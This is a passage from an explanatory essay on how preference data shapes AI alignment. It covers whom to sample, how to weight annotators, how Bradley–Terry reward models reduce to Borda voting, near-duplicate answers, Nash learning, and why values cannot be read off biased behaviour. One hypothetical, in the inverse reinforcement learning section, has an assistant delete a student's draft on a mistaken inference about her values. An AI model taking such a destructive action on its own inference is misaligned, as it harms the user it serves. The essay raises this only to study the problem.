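| Equal weight per country | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| By users | 30% | 70% | 38% |

Each of these can be an unbiased estimate, but of a different quantity. The first estimates the share of the two countries' people who approve, and the second estimates the average of the two national approval rates. The third estimates the share of the chatbot's users who approve, if users in each country approve at the same rate as their compatriots. A developer who wants only answers that most people approve of would keep this answer under the first weighting and drop it under the third.

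Researchers have a reason to count countries equally when they want to compare them. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately language models reproduce survey answers from 59 countries, counting each country once in their averages. They found that models did better for richer and more technologically advanced countries. An average weighted by population would have mostly reflected a few very large countries.

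The drawback of weighting countries equally is that the result depends on where borders are drawn. If country B split into two countries, each with the same opinions as before, the average would fall from 50% to 40%. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) give the same warning about counting perspectives equally in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, since splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence.

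### What weighting can repair

Survey researchers rarely get a sample that matches their target population, so they give each respondent a weight, usually the group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, which was meant to have equal numbers of men and women. Of its 1,192 annotators in India, however, 69% were men and 30% were women. To correct this, a developer could give each man a weight of about 0.7 and each woman about 1.7. If 60% of the men and 40% of the women preferred some answer, the weights would change the estimated share who prefer it from 54% to 50%. Weighting also reduces precision, so the weighted sample would be about as informative as a balanced sample of 1,000.

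Weighting cannot correct for groups that are missing from the dataset altogether. The instructions were in English, so all the annotators needed some English, and the dataset contains nobody in India who speaks only Hindi.

Weighting can also mislead when the people who answered differ from the rest of their group, as in the survey on short answers. Annotators over 55 struggled with the software, and many needed help by live video call. Those who persisted may be more comfortable with technology than most people their age. Balancing some traits also does not balance the rest. Zhang and colleagues selected a subset of their American annotators to balance age, gender and ethnicity, but 41% of the subset had at least some graduate education, almost the same share as in the full American sample. They warn against treating such subsets as fully representative.

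If a developer pools preference data without setting weights, the groups and individuals who supply more data have more influence. In Community Alignment, India supplied 33% of the annotators but has about two thirds of the five countries' combined population, while France supplied 14% and has about 3%. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, but the maximum was 249. Training on the pooled data would therefore give India less influence than its share of the population, and would give the busiest annotators the most influence. It is hard to think of a target population for which those weights would be right.

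### Who answers and who bears the consequences

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company whose chatbot helps American high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which content they find helpful, including information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer other content, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This slightly improves the service for most users but badly hurts the students who need the grant.

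Suppose that 80% of customers have high incomes, and that 10% of these and 90% of low-income customers want to see the information. Then 26% of all customers want it, and the company's data could estimate that figure without any bias. The company might decide that it ought to represent all high school students, 40% of whom have low incomes. The figure would rise to 42%, and the majority would still prefer other content. A better sample does not rescue the low-income students here, because a label records which content someone prefers and not how much depends on it. (How training combines such labels into one score is a further question.)

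Siththaranjan and colleagues trace the problem to "hidden context", facts that affect people's labels but that the reward model never receives. If the model received each student's income, it could learn to show the information to the students who want it. But the company would first have to notice that income matters.

Some evidence from real ratings suggests that the choice of annotators affects how well a model suits other people. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew groups of participants from the PRISM dataset, let each group pick the language model it rated highest, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. In the American sample, models picked by 100 men suited the population less well than models picked by 100 people of both sexes. Models picked by 100 white people suited the population as a whole better than models picked by a representative 100, but suited non-white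 people worse. So a developer who wants the highest average rating might reasonably recruit different annotators from one who wants to protect minorities.

Some people affected by a model never use it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient whose doctor uses a language model to take clinical notes. The patient's family, the insurer and the hospital also have a stake in those notes. Ziems and colleagues give no formula for choosing among these people, but suggest asking who is most likely to be harmed and who has little say in the design. Even a perfect sample of the model's users would leave out most of the patients.

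### How three datasets found their annotators

PRISM, Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena all contain human preferences about AI answers, but their makers found people in very different ways.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries | 3,603 people in the US, India, Brazil, Italy and France | Anyone who visits the website |
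| Recruitment | Paid workers on the research platform Prolific | Paid workers hired through a data-labelling company | Volunteers |
| Prompts | Participants' own, partly steered towards values and controversy | 1,146 preset prompts, plus annotators' own | Visitors' own |
| Closest population | British and American adults, for two subsamples | English-knowing adults in each of the five countries, for balanced subsets | The site's own voters |

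Kirk and colleagues recruited two samples to match British and American census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, and tried to recruit similar numbers of people from other regions of the world. The resulting dataset is much broader than most preference datasets but does not represent the world's population. About 65% of the participants were white, and only 31 of the 1,500 (about 2%) were Muslim, compared with about a quarter of people worldwide. Even the matched samples include only people who do paid online tasks.

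Zhang and colleagues instead aimed to represent the people in each country who already use generative AI. They gave the labelling company target figures for age, gender, education and ethnicity, but the first round of recruitment missed them by a wide margin. A second round focused on the missing groups, and the researchers then selected balanced subsets totalling 2,215 people. Because they had stated a target, they could report how far they fell short of it. But they had no figures for the ethnicity of AI users and used those for the whole population, so the target itself mixed two populations.

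Chatbot Arena has no target population. Its visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out, the site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a model's reputation cannot sway anyone. This removes one kind of measurement bias but doesn't change who visits. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports over 240,000 votes from what it calls a diverse user base, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) puts the later total at over 3 million. But a diverse crowd may not match any particular population, and more votes from the same kinds of visitor would not change that. Kirk and colleagues consider the site's community narrow and list it among datasets that lack the contributor demographics needed to weight the votes.

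Outsiders cannot make even this comparison for most commercial models. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviews the public documentation for six model families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers usually explained what kind of labels they collected, but gave few details about how they chose annotators or prompts.

### Prompts are a sample too

Each preference label concerns one prompt, so a dataset samples prompts as well as people. Suppose annotators prefer a frank opinion to a neutral summary in 70% of conversations about values or controversies, and in 30% of other conversations. Kirk and colleagues asked each participant for two conversations about something important to them, two about something controversial and two about anything at all. If the last two avoid such topics, annotators in a dataset with this mix would prefer the frank opinion 57% of the time. On a chatbot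 where a tenth of conversations concern values or controversies, the same people would prefer it 34% of the time, so the majority preference would be for the neutral summary.

Something like this happened in PRISM, where Zephyr-7b, a small open model, ranked high in conversations about controversies but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Kirk and colleagues also applied their ranking method to votes from Chatbot Arena and found that GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in Arena. They suggest that the topics, people or incentives might explain the gap. The two datasets differ in all three, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

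People and topics are hard to separate within PRISM as well. Older participants talked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from any other region. When annotators write their own prompts, a developer who changes the mix of people also changes the mix of prompts. Preset prompts avoid this. In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare different people's judgments of the same answers.

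But someone has to write the preset prompts. Zhang and colleagues had a language model generate them, and told it to leave out politics, physical and mental health, human rights and several other subjects. They also favoured the kinds of request on which an earlier survey had found the most disagreement. The first decision probably lowers the amount of disagreement in the data and the second raises it, so the preset prompts are a poor guide to how often people disagree in ordinary use. (Annotators could still raise politics or religion in their own prompts, and the instructions encouraged them to.)

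That earlier survey also showed that how much the choice of people matters can depend on the prompts. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people to represent the adults of the same five countries, and asked them to choose between answers to everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel plans. The answers differed along dimensions that researchers had derived from questions about subjects on which countries differ a great deal, like God, abortion and national pride. For the everyday requests, people disagreed widely within each country, but the pattern was similar in all five. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the countries were similar because the requests were not political. If they are right, the choice between weighting by population and weighting by users would make little difference to a dataset about travel plans but a large difference to one about abortion.

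The right mix of prompts depends on what the data are for, as does the right mix of people. A developer could aim for the mix of prompts that users actually send, but questions about a suspected overdose are rare, and the developer might want far more of them than that mix would include.

### Covering views, following a view and matching shares

All the examples so far assume that a dataset should show what share of people prefer something. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on how AI models should handle disagreement. They distinguish three objectives and illustrate them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

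A model might try to cover the range of views that people support, such as expanding broadly, expanding with exemptions and keeping the present access. Wu and Bodhwani call this Overton pluralism. It might instead follow a particular view on request, such as giving priority to people with limited mobility, which they call steerable pluralism. Or it might give the three views in the same proportions as people in a population hold them, such as 50%, 30% and 20%, which they call distributional pluralism.

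"Unbiased" fits the last objective best, because a sample can estimate shares. If the goal is instead to cover the range of views, a developer might deliberately recruit more people from small minorities than their numbers justify, because a sample of 50 will miss a view held by 2% of people more than a third of the time. That would bias an estimate of shares but improve a list of views. Wu and Bodhwani add that the list must be valid. If a model gives two of the three real views and one that nobody holds, it has covered two thirds of the views, but a third of its list is spurious.

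Each objective also needs what Wu and Bodhwani call a human reference, the people whose judgments define success. This can be a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup such as an age group. Only 29 of the 70 works met their requirement to specify both an objective and a reference based on real people's answers. None of the 29 tested whether a model covers the views held in a particular country or subgroup. Wu and Bodhwani caution that these counts describe only the works they found.

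The reference matters because a model can exactly match a population's overall choices and still be wrong about every group in it. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, two groups of equal size choose option A 80% and 20% of the time, and a model predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second. The model's overall rate matches the population's at 50%, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

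Exact reversals would be easy to notice with unequal weights. If the first group were nine times as large as the second, people would choose A 74% of the time and the model 26%. But a model that predicted 82% for the large group and 2% for the small one would also match the overall 74%. It would be nearly right about the large group but miss almost all the support for A in the small one. Population weighting makes errors about minorities especially easy to overlook.

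### Would finer groups solve the problem?

Reporting every group separately would expose both of these errors, provided each group contains enough people. The balanced American subset of Community Alignment has 350 annotators. If they were a random sample and split evenly on some question, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. Dividing them by two genders, four age bands and five ethnic groups produces 40 groups of about nine people each, with a margin of about 33 points. Some groups would be even smaller, with about two Asian women aged 55 or over if age, gender and ethnicity are unrelated in the subset. Getting the margin down to five points in all 40 groups would take more than 15,000 Americans, as many people as YouGov surveyed in five countries.

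Broader groups have enough people but can be misleading. In PRISM, 94% of the participants in the Middle East group were from Israel, so a model trained to suit "the Middle East" would mostly suit Israelis. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge this and say they had too few participants to test many finer combinations.

Statisticians often compromise by partial pooling, which pulls the estimate for a small group towards that of a larger one. Suppose all four people in a small group approve of an answer, compared with 60% of the larger group it belongs to. A pooled estimate that gives the larger group three times as much weight would be 70%. This is usually closer to the truth than 100% because pooling greatly reduces variance, but it is biased whenever the small group really differs from the larger one. The most accurate estimate for a small group is therefore often a biased one. Wu and Bodhwani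 accept pooling if researchers state its assumptions. They also recommend checking questions on which groups agree, because a model that produces differences there is reproducing stereotypes.

Finer groups also leave open which groups to use, since every annotator belongs to many, as in the reference class problem. And they do not determine how to combine the results. In the example of the two countries, the developer knows both approval rates exactly, and the overall figure can still be 74%, 50% or 38%. (Who may choose between them is a separate question.)

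The developer could give each country the answer that most of its people prefer, instead of combining judgments across countries. This works well for questions such as how formal an email should be. It works less well when a chatbot knows nothing about the person asking and needs a default, or when the answer affects someone else, such as a patient whose doctor uses a model to take notes.

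## Does the choice of answers to compare change the values learned?

After deciding whom to ask and about which prompts, a developer still has to choose which answers to show. A language model usually writes the answers, so its tendencies affect how often each kind appears. When people disagree, the mix of answers can determine which one a reward model ranks first, even if the developer has measured every preference without bias.

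Suppose a user asks whether to leave a steady job to start a business. Answer A gives a frank recommendation, B lists the pros and cons, and C declines to advise. One hundred annotators match the target population exactly, and each has a sincere and stable ranking of the three answers.

| Ranking, best to worst | Annotators |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50 |
| B, A, C | 5 |
| B, C, A | 35 |
| C, A, B | 10 |

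Suppose annotators prefer answer A to B by 60 to 40, A to C by 55 to 45, and B to C by 90 to 10. Voting theorists call A the Condorcet winner because a majority prefers it to each alternative. But a reward model trained on these choices will rank A first only if C is fairly rare in the comparisons.

### How training settles a disagreement

Developers train a reward model by adjusting its scores to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each comparison adds

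log(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser))))

to the loss. A comparison adds 0.13 if the winner's score is two points above the loser's, and 2.13 if it is two points below.

Minimising this loss turns out to be a way of holding an election. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey what social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, can contribute to AI training. They connect reward models to a voting rule named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it in the eighteenth century. Let D(z) be the share of answer z among the answers sampled for comparison, and let P(y over z) be the share of people who prefer y to z. The Borda score of y is

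Borda(y) = Σ D(z) × P(y over z)

where the sum runs over every answer z. It is the probability that a random person prefers y to a randomly sampled answer, and a comparison of y with itself counts as one half. According to the theorem, if the developer has unlimited comparisons and can give each answer any score, the scores that minimise the loss rank the answers exactly by their Borda scores.

The proof is short. When the loss is at its minimum, its derivative with respect to each score is zero. For the score of y, that derivative is

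D(y) × Σ D(z) × [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y over z)]

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the Bradley–Terry probability. Setting this to zero and dividing by D(y) gives

Borda(y) = Σ D(z) × σ(r(y) − r(z))

The right-hand side depends on y only through r(y) and increases with r(y), so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher learned score.

The mix of sampled answers enters the derivative in two places. D(y), the share of y itself, cancels, but D(z), the mix of answers y is compared with, stays in the final equation and so affects what the reward model learns. A tennis player's win rate also depends on the opponents, and Ernst Zermelo derived the same equation in 1929 while studying tournaments.

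In the example, if a, b and c are the shares of A, B and C among the sampled answers, then

Borda(A) = 0.5a + 0.6b + 0.55c

Borda(B) = 0.4a + 0.5b + 0.9c

Since a + b = 1 − c, A's score minus B's is 0.1(1 − c) − 0.35c, which simplifies to 0.1 − 0.45c. A therefore ranks first only if c is below 2/9, or about 22%.

| Shares of A, B and C | Borda score of A | Borda score of B | Borda score of C | Ranked first |
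|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 0.55 | 0.495 | 0.30 | A |
| One third each | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.35 | B |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 0.55 | 0.675 | 0.39 | B |

C never comes first, but how often it appears in the comparisons determines whether A or B does. B beats C far more often than A does, so adding comparisons with C helps B more than A.

One could reasonably want B to win, since only 10 annotators rank it last, while 35 rank A last. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda's rule tends to favour this kind of broadly acceptable compromise. One could also reasonably want the majority's favourite to win. It is harder to defend letting the outcome depend on how often a language model declines to answer.

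Real reward models do not fully meet the theorem's conditions. They are trained on few comparisons, and they score every answer with one shared set of parameters, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model of this kind can rank one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first. Practical training can therefore depart from Borda's rule, but the proof gives no reason to think these departures would cancel the effect of sampling.

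### Disagreement that the model cannot see

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the Borda result for any hidden context, assuming pairs are sampled uniformly. Hidden context includes the annotator's identity, momentary errors, the day of the week and the instructions. Annotators for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset chose the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. A reward model trained on all the comparisons has no input showing which standard applied, so it combines the two standards as if they came from two groups of voters.

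As in the college chatbot example, the labels do not record how much each person cares. Suppose that 60 people find one answer better by 1 point on a scale of benefit, and 40 find it worse by 10 points. The answer wins 60% of comparisons although it is worse by 3.4 points on average. If people could rate the benefits accurately, averaging their ratings would favor the other answer. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that even with two annotators, two answers and unlimited comparisons, no method can reliably recover the annotators' average scores from the comparisons.

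Annotators who understand the rule can also exploit it. In the example with equal shares, B wins with a score of 0.60. If 16 of the 50 people who rank A first falsely said they preferred C to B, B's score would fall to 0.547 and A would win with 0.55. Siththaranjan and colleagues use voting theory to show that this incentive to misreport is a general problem.

In distributional preference learning, the model estimates a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one. On HH-RLHF, the method detected where helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. Preferring answers whose scores varied less then made the reward model much less likely to favour answers to disguised harmful requests. Developers still have to decide what to do when the method shows that labels conflict.

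### When no set of scores fits

The 100 annotators' preferences cannot come from a Bradley–Terry model. A beats B by 60 to 40, and B beats C by 90 to 10. Under the model, these odds multiply to 1.5 × 9, or 13.5 to 1, so A should beat C by about 93 to 7, but it wins by only 55 to 45.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training in such cases produces the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true preferences, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one set of probabilities approximates another. When the pairs in the example have equal shares of the data, the closest model scores B about 0.22 above A.

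| Comparison | Annotators | Closest Bradley–Terry model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 45% |
| A over C | 55% | 70% |
| B over C | 90% | 75% |

Every prediction is off by about 15 points, and the model predicts the wrong winner between A and B. But the errors cancel in each answer's average. For example, A's two percentages add up to 115 in both columns. If the developer compared A with B more often, the model would fit that pair better and the others worse.

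Collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not solve this. Pukdee and colleagues trained models on artificial preferences that either followed a Bradley–Terry model or departed from it. The closest Bradley–Terry model was the same in both cases. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in predicted preferences fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the preferences followed the model. When they departed from it, the error fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 points, although the learned scores were approaching the best available fit.

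A developer can guarantee a good fit by choosing where the answers come from. Pukdee and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly if, for each prompt, the preferred answer comes from a "good" source and the rejected answer comes independently from a "bad" one. An answer's score is then the logarithm of how many times more likely the good source is to produce it than the bad one. But this perfect fit is no evidence about human values, since the developer could label any two sources "good" and "bad" and the model would fit just as well.

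*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) shows how much sampling can change an answer's rank. It studies identity preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model directly on comparisons. If the model initially gives every answer equal probability, the method ranks answers by the same sampling-weighted win rate as the Borda score, so the paper's examples also apply to idealised reward models.

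Suppose there are four answers, A, B, C and D. A is the best, beating each of the others by 51 to 49. B beats both C and D by 99 to 1, and C beats D by the same margin. If nearly all the sampled answers are D, then B and C each win about 99% of their comparisons and A wins only 51%, so A ranks third by win rate. If nearly all are C, A ranks second. With 100 answers arranged in the same way, a developer could put the best one anywhere from first to ninety-ninth by choosing which answer to sample most.

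Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed mix of answers always puts the Condorcet winner first, not even the seemingly neutral one that samples every answer equally often. For any particular set of preferences with a Condorcet winner, sampling the winner almost every time does work, because the winner then scores about one half and every rival scores less. But choosing that mix requires knowing the winner beforehand, and a developer who knew it would have little need for the comparisons.

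### Near-duplicate answers

The mix can change by accident when a language model writes the same answer in several ways. Suppose a model produces four versions of A, four of B and two of C, and the developer samples all ten equally often. C's share is 20%, so A wins by 0.55 to 0.54. If the model adds one more paraphrase of C, C's share rises to 27% and B wins by 0.57 to 0.55, even though the annotators' preferences haven't changed.

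Voting theorists call such near-duplicates clones, and Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard reward learning is sensitive to them. They also ran a small test with the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original comparisons scored romantic descriptions highest, but one trained after the researchers added near-duplicates scored descriptions of art highest.

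Their solution is to weight each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Near-duplicates then share a weight instead of each counting in full. In the Paris test, the weighted method gave nearly the same scores with and without duplicates.

Weighting makes the result stable, but someone still has to choose the weights. If the developer treats A, B and C as equally large regions of the space, C gets a weight of one third and B wins, however many paraphrases there are. If C's region is only a fifth of the space, A wins. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on which measure of similarity and which space of answers are chosen. Procaccia and colleagues say that their test was built to demonstrate the problem and does not show how common it is in practice.

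### When the mix does not matter

Defenders of standard training can reply that these examples use unusual preferences. If preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly, and every pair appears often enough, training recovers the same scores whatever the mix of pairs. Chen and colleagues prove the converse for direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model without a separate reward model. This method gives the same result under every mix only if the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly.

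A weaker condition is enough to prevent the mix of comparisons from reversing the ranking. Preferences are strongly transitive if the answers can be ordered so that, for any three in that order, the first beats the third by a margin at least as large as its margin over the second and the second's margin over the third. A higher answer then does at least as well as a lower one against every opponent, so its average is at least as high under any mix. The 100 annotators' preferences violate this condition because A beats C by only 55 to 45 while B beats C by 90 to 10. If A beat C by 95 to 5 instead, A would come first under every mix.

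Strong transitivity is plausible when answers differ mainly in quality. Nearly everyone prefers a correct proof to a flawed one, and a flawed one to gibberish, and the preference for the correct proof over gibberish should be the strongest. Strong transitivity is less plausible when each answer is better in a different way, as when one is frank and another is cautious.

Chen and colleagues checked how often the condition holds in 7,497 sets of four answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. They found that 4,924 sets (66%) were strongly transitive and 118 (1.6%) contained a cycle, in which a first answer beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. The remaining third had neither property, so sampling might change the ranking there even without a cycle. The researchers derived the preferences from ratings, not from votes on pairs. For each pair, they picked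 a rated quality at random, such as correctness or verbosity, and converted the difference in ratings into a probability. Judging different pairs by different qualities may create conflicts that real annotators would not have, so the 66% is only a rough guide.

AI judges are easier to test because researchers can ask them the same question many times. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven openly available models to choose between items in four tasks, including comparing jokes and city populations. In nearly every case, the models violated strong transitivity more than random noise around a single ranking could explain. In dilemmas about a runaway car, one model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. *LFQA-HP-1M*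 (2026), a dataset about long answers, reports such cycles in 4.7% to 15.3% of the judgments it tested from three older AI models. These results matter for developers who replace annotators with AI feedback, but they do not measure how often people's preferences are inconsistent in the same way.

Chawla and colleagues also found that human choices in the car dilemmas fit a mixture of about 2.6 rankings better than a single one. Such a mixture can violate strong transitivity, as the 100 annotators do, but it doesn't have to. The researchers did not run the transitivity test on people, and theory is of little help here. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if everyone's ranking is random, a majority cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. People's rankings of answers are far from random, so this result probably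 overstates the risk of a cycle.

Even when the choice of answers to compare doesn't change their ranking, it can change the gaps between their scores. Chen and colleagues show that, for strongly transitive preferences, sampling popular answers more often can widen these gaps, which makes the trained model give those answers more probability. Many developers then use the new model to write the next round's answers. If each round also starts from the latest model, the model eventually puts nearly all the probability on one answer. Where preferences form a cycle, the model's most probable answer can instead keep changing from round to round. According to Chen and colleagues' analysis, mixing in answers from a fixed source and keeping the model close to an older version can prevent this instability.

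### Other ways to combine the labels

Some developers replace each split vote with the majority's choice before training, which amounts to using another voting rule, perhaps without intending to. The reward model then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which is known as Copeland's rule. In the example, A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first under any mix. But this rule counts a majority of 51 to 49 as much as one of 99 to 1, so it suits only a project that treats disagreement as error.

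Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy, a set of probabilities for giving each answer, that no other policy would beat on average in a vote. It does this without scoring the answers. When there is a Condorcet winner, the policy always gives that answer, so in the example it would choose A for every value of c. If the majority preferences form an evenly balanced cycle of three answers, it gives each answer a third of the time. The result depends on which answers are available but not on how often they appear in the data, provided the developer can estimate every pairwise preference. Exact duplicates do not affect it, though Halpern and colleagues point out that near-duplicates still can. In practice, developers add a penalty that keeps the policy close to an earlier model, so the result also depends on that model.

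Nash learning also has the best guarantee known for welfare, the average benefit that people get from the answers. Researchers measure the possible loss by distortion, which is the welfare of the best policy divided by that of the chosen one. Suppose each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model, and a person picks the better of two answers 98% of the time when their benefits to that person differ as much as possible. The best single policy can then provide at most about 2.1 times the welfare of the Nash policy. No method that gives everyone the same policy and asks each person for one comparison can guarantee a better ratio in general. As people's choices become more reliable, the worst case for standard reward learning becomes at least about twice as bad as for Nash learning. These are worst cases, so they do not imply that Nash learning does better on a typical prompt.

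A policy can do well on average and still serve a minority badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to many overlapping groups at once by letting the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the best single policy was 1.28 times as good as the Nash policy for the worst-off group, but only 1.08 times as good as the groupwise one. As with multicalibration, the developer has to choose the groups beforehand.

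Asking people for more than one comparison can help measure how strongly they feel. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured, two comparisons per person are enough to tell an indifferent population from one split between two strongly opposed camps. The developer would then have to choose whether to favour the answer with the highest average benefit or one that is acceptable to both camps.

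## Can values be inferred from behaviour that is itself biased?

A developer who distrusts ratings could watch what people do instead. Observing behaviour requires no rating scale or list of answers to compare, and people usually have more at stake in what they do than in a labelling task. But behaviour can be biased in a second sense, by departing from what would serve a person's own values. People overspend, oversleep and miss deadlines they meant to meet, so even a perfect record of behaviour can misrepresent their values.

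### From behaviour to a reward

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward, a number that measures how good each action is in each situation, and searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning, a problem Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000, infers the reward from the behaviour. Skalse and Abate explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that every such inference needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how a person's rewards lead to actions.

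The most common assumption is noisy rationality, which makes better actions more likely but not certain:

P(action) ∝ e^(β × value of the action)

Here β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. With two actions and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model, so developers who train a reward model on preference labels already assume that annotators are noisily rational. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that a reward learned this way does not measure people's welfare without further assumptions.

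Even if the assumption is true, behaviour doesn't completely determine the reward, because only differences between rewards matter, as with Bradley–Terry scores. If someone orders coffee 80% of the time and tea 20%, rewards of 1.39 for coffee and 0 for tea explain this when β = 1. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that the logarithms of the observed frequencies, here −0.22 and −1.61, also work as rewards. This ambiguity is mild, because coffee's reward is 1.39 higher than tea's either way.

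Systematic errors are harder to handle. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. People often underestimate how long work will take, but a model of noisy rationality gives no reason to favour that explanation. An observer who blames impatience instead might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. An assistant that acted on this conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

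### One behaviour, opposite values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether an observer could work out a person's rewards and biases together. They give the observer every advantage, including perfect knowledge of what the person would do in every possible situation. Call this complete pattern of behaviour π. Let R be the person's reward, and let p be the planner, meaning everything, rational or not, that turns a reward into actions. The observer needs to find a pair for which

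p(R) = π

Any reward can be part of such a pair, because it can be combined with a planner that produces π whatever the reward is. The observer is like someone who knows that two numbers multiply to 12 and wants to know the first. It could be 3, 2 or −3, since −3 times −4 is 12.

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three extreme pairs that fit any behaviour:

- a rational planner, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for everything else
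- a planner that always picks the worst action, with the signs of those rewards reversed
- a planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of zero for everything

The competing explanations of a person's behaviour all predict the same actions in every situation, so further observation cannot separate them. A wrong guess could lead to a large loss. Using an earlier theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever a system does on the person's behalf, there is a reward that fits the behaviour and under which the system's loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

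### A smoker who wants to quit

Suppose Dana smokes on eight evenings out of ten and tells her friends that she wants to quit. An app records both facts accurately. A developer uses her behaviour to estimate that smoking serves her values on 80% of evenings. In the formula for bias, θ is the true share of evenings on which it does.

| Reading | Dana's mistakes | True share, θ | Bias of the 80% estimate |
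|---|---|---|---|
| She wants exactly what she does | None | 80% | 0 |
| She does the opposite of what she wants | All ten evenings, and saying she wants to quit | 20% | +60 points |
| She has no goals | None, since she has no goals to fall short of | Undefined | Undefined |
| She wants to quit but is addicted | The eight evenings on which she smokes | 0% | +80 points |

On the first reading, Dana may talk about quitting because it pleases her friends, so the developer should ignore her words and trust the record of her smoking. On the last, the developer should trust her words and correct the record for bias. The app's data fit all the readings equally well, including the second and third, which most people would find absurd. Watching Dana for another thousand evenings, or after a rise in cigarette prices, would not show which reading is right, because each can be extended to cover whatever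 she does.

*Data for IRL*, an online summary of research on the data needed for value learning, gives the similar case of an addict who takes a drug despite knowing the harm. It suggests that ideal data would be free of influences such as temptation, social norms and manipulation, so that only values affected behaviour, but adds that any real dataset would probably contain them. The ideal is also circular, because to remove the evenings when Dana gave in to temptation, a developer would already have to know that she did not value smoking on those evenings.

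### Why simplicity does not pick the right reading

Many theories fit any set of observations, and scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether this principle would help to infer values from biased behaviour. They measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Applying the planner to the reward turns any pair that fits the behaviour into a program for that behaviour, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest such program. The extreme pairs are among the simplest available because they need little more than that program. For example, rewarding Dana for whatever she does takes a program that predicts her actions and a line that checks whether an action matches the prediction.

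Even if we exclude them by hand, a sensible planner and reward that fit the behaviour will still fit it when both are reversed. A program that looks for the lowest number is about as long as one that looks for the highest, so simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer Dana's real values to their exact opposites.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible pair is much more complex than the extreme ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

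This last claim is a conjecture, and the argument for it has a gap. A sensible pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to describe the behaviour, since people's values and habits of thought presumably cause what they do. In that case, always choosing the shortest program would give the right pair. But the extreme and reversed pairs would be only slightly longer, and the length of a program depends on the programming language, so a different language could change which pair is shortest.

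### Learning biases from many tasks

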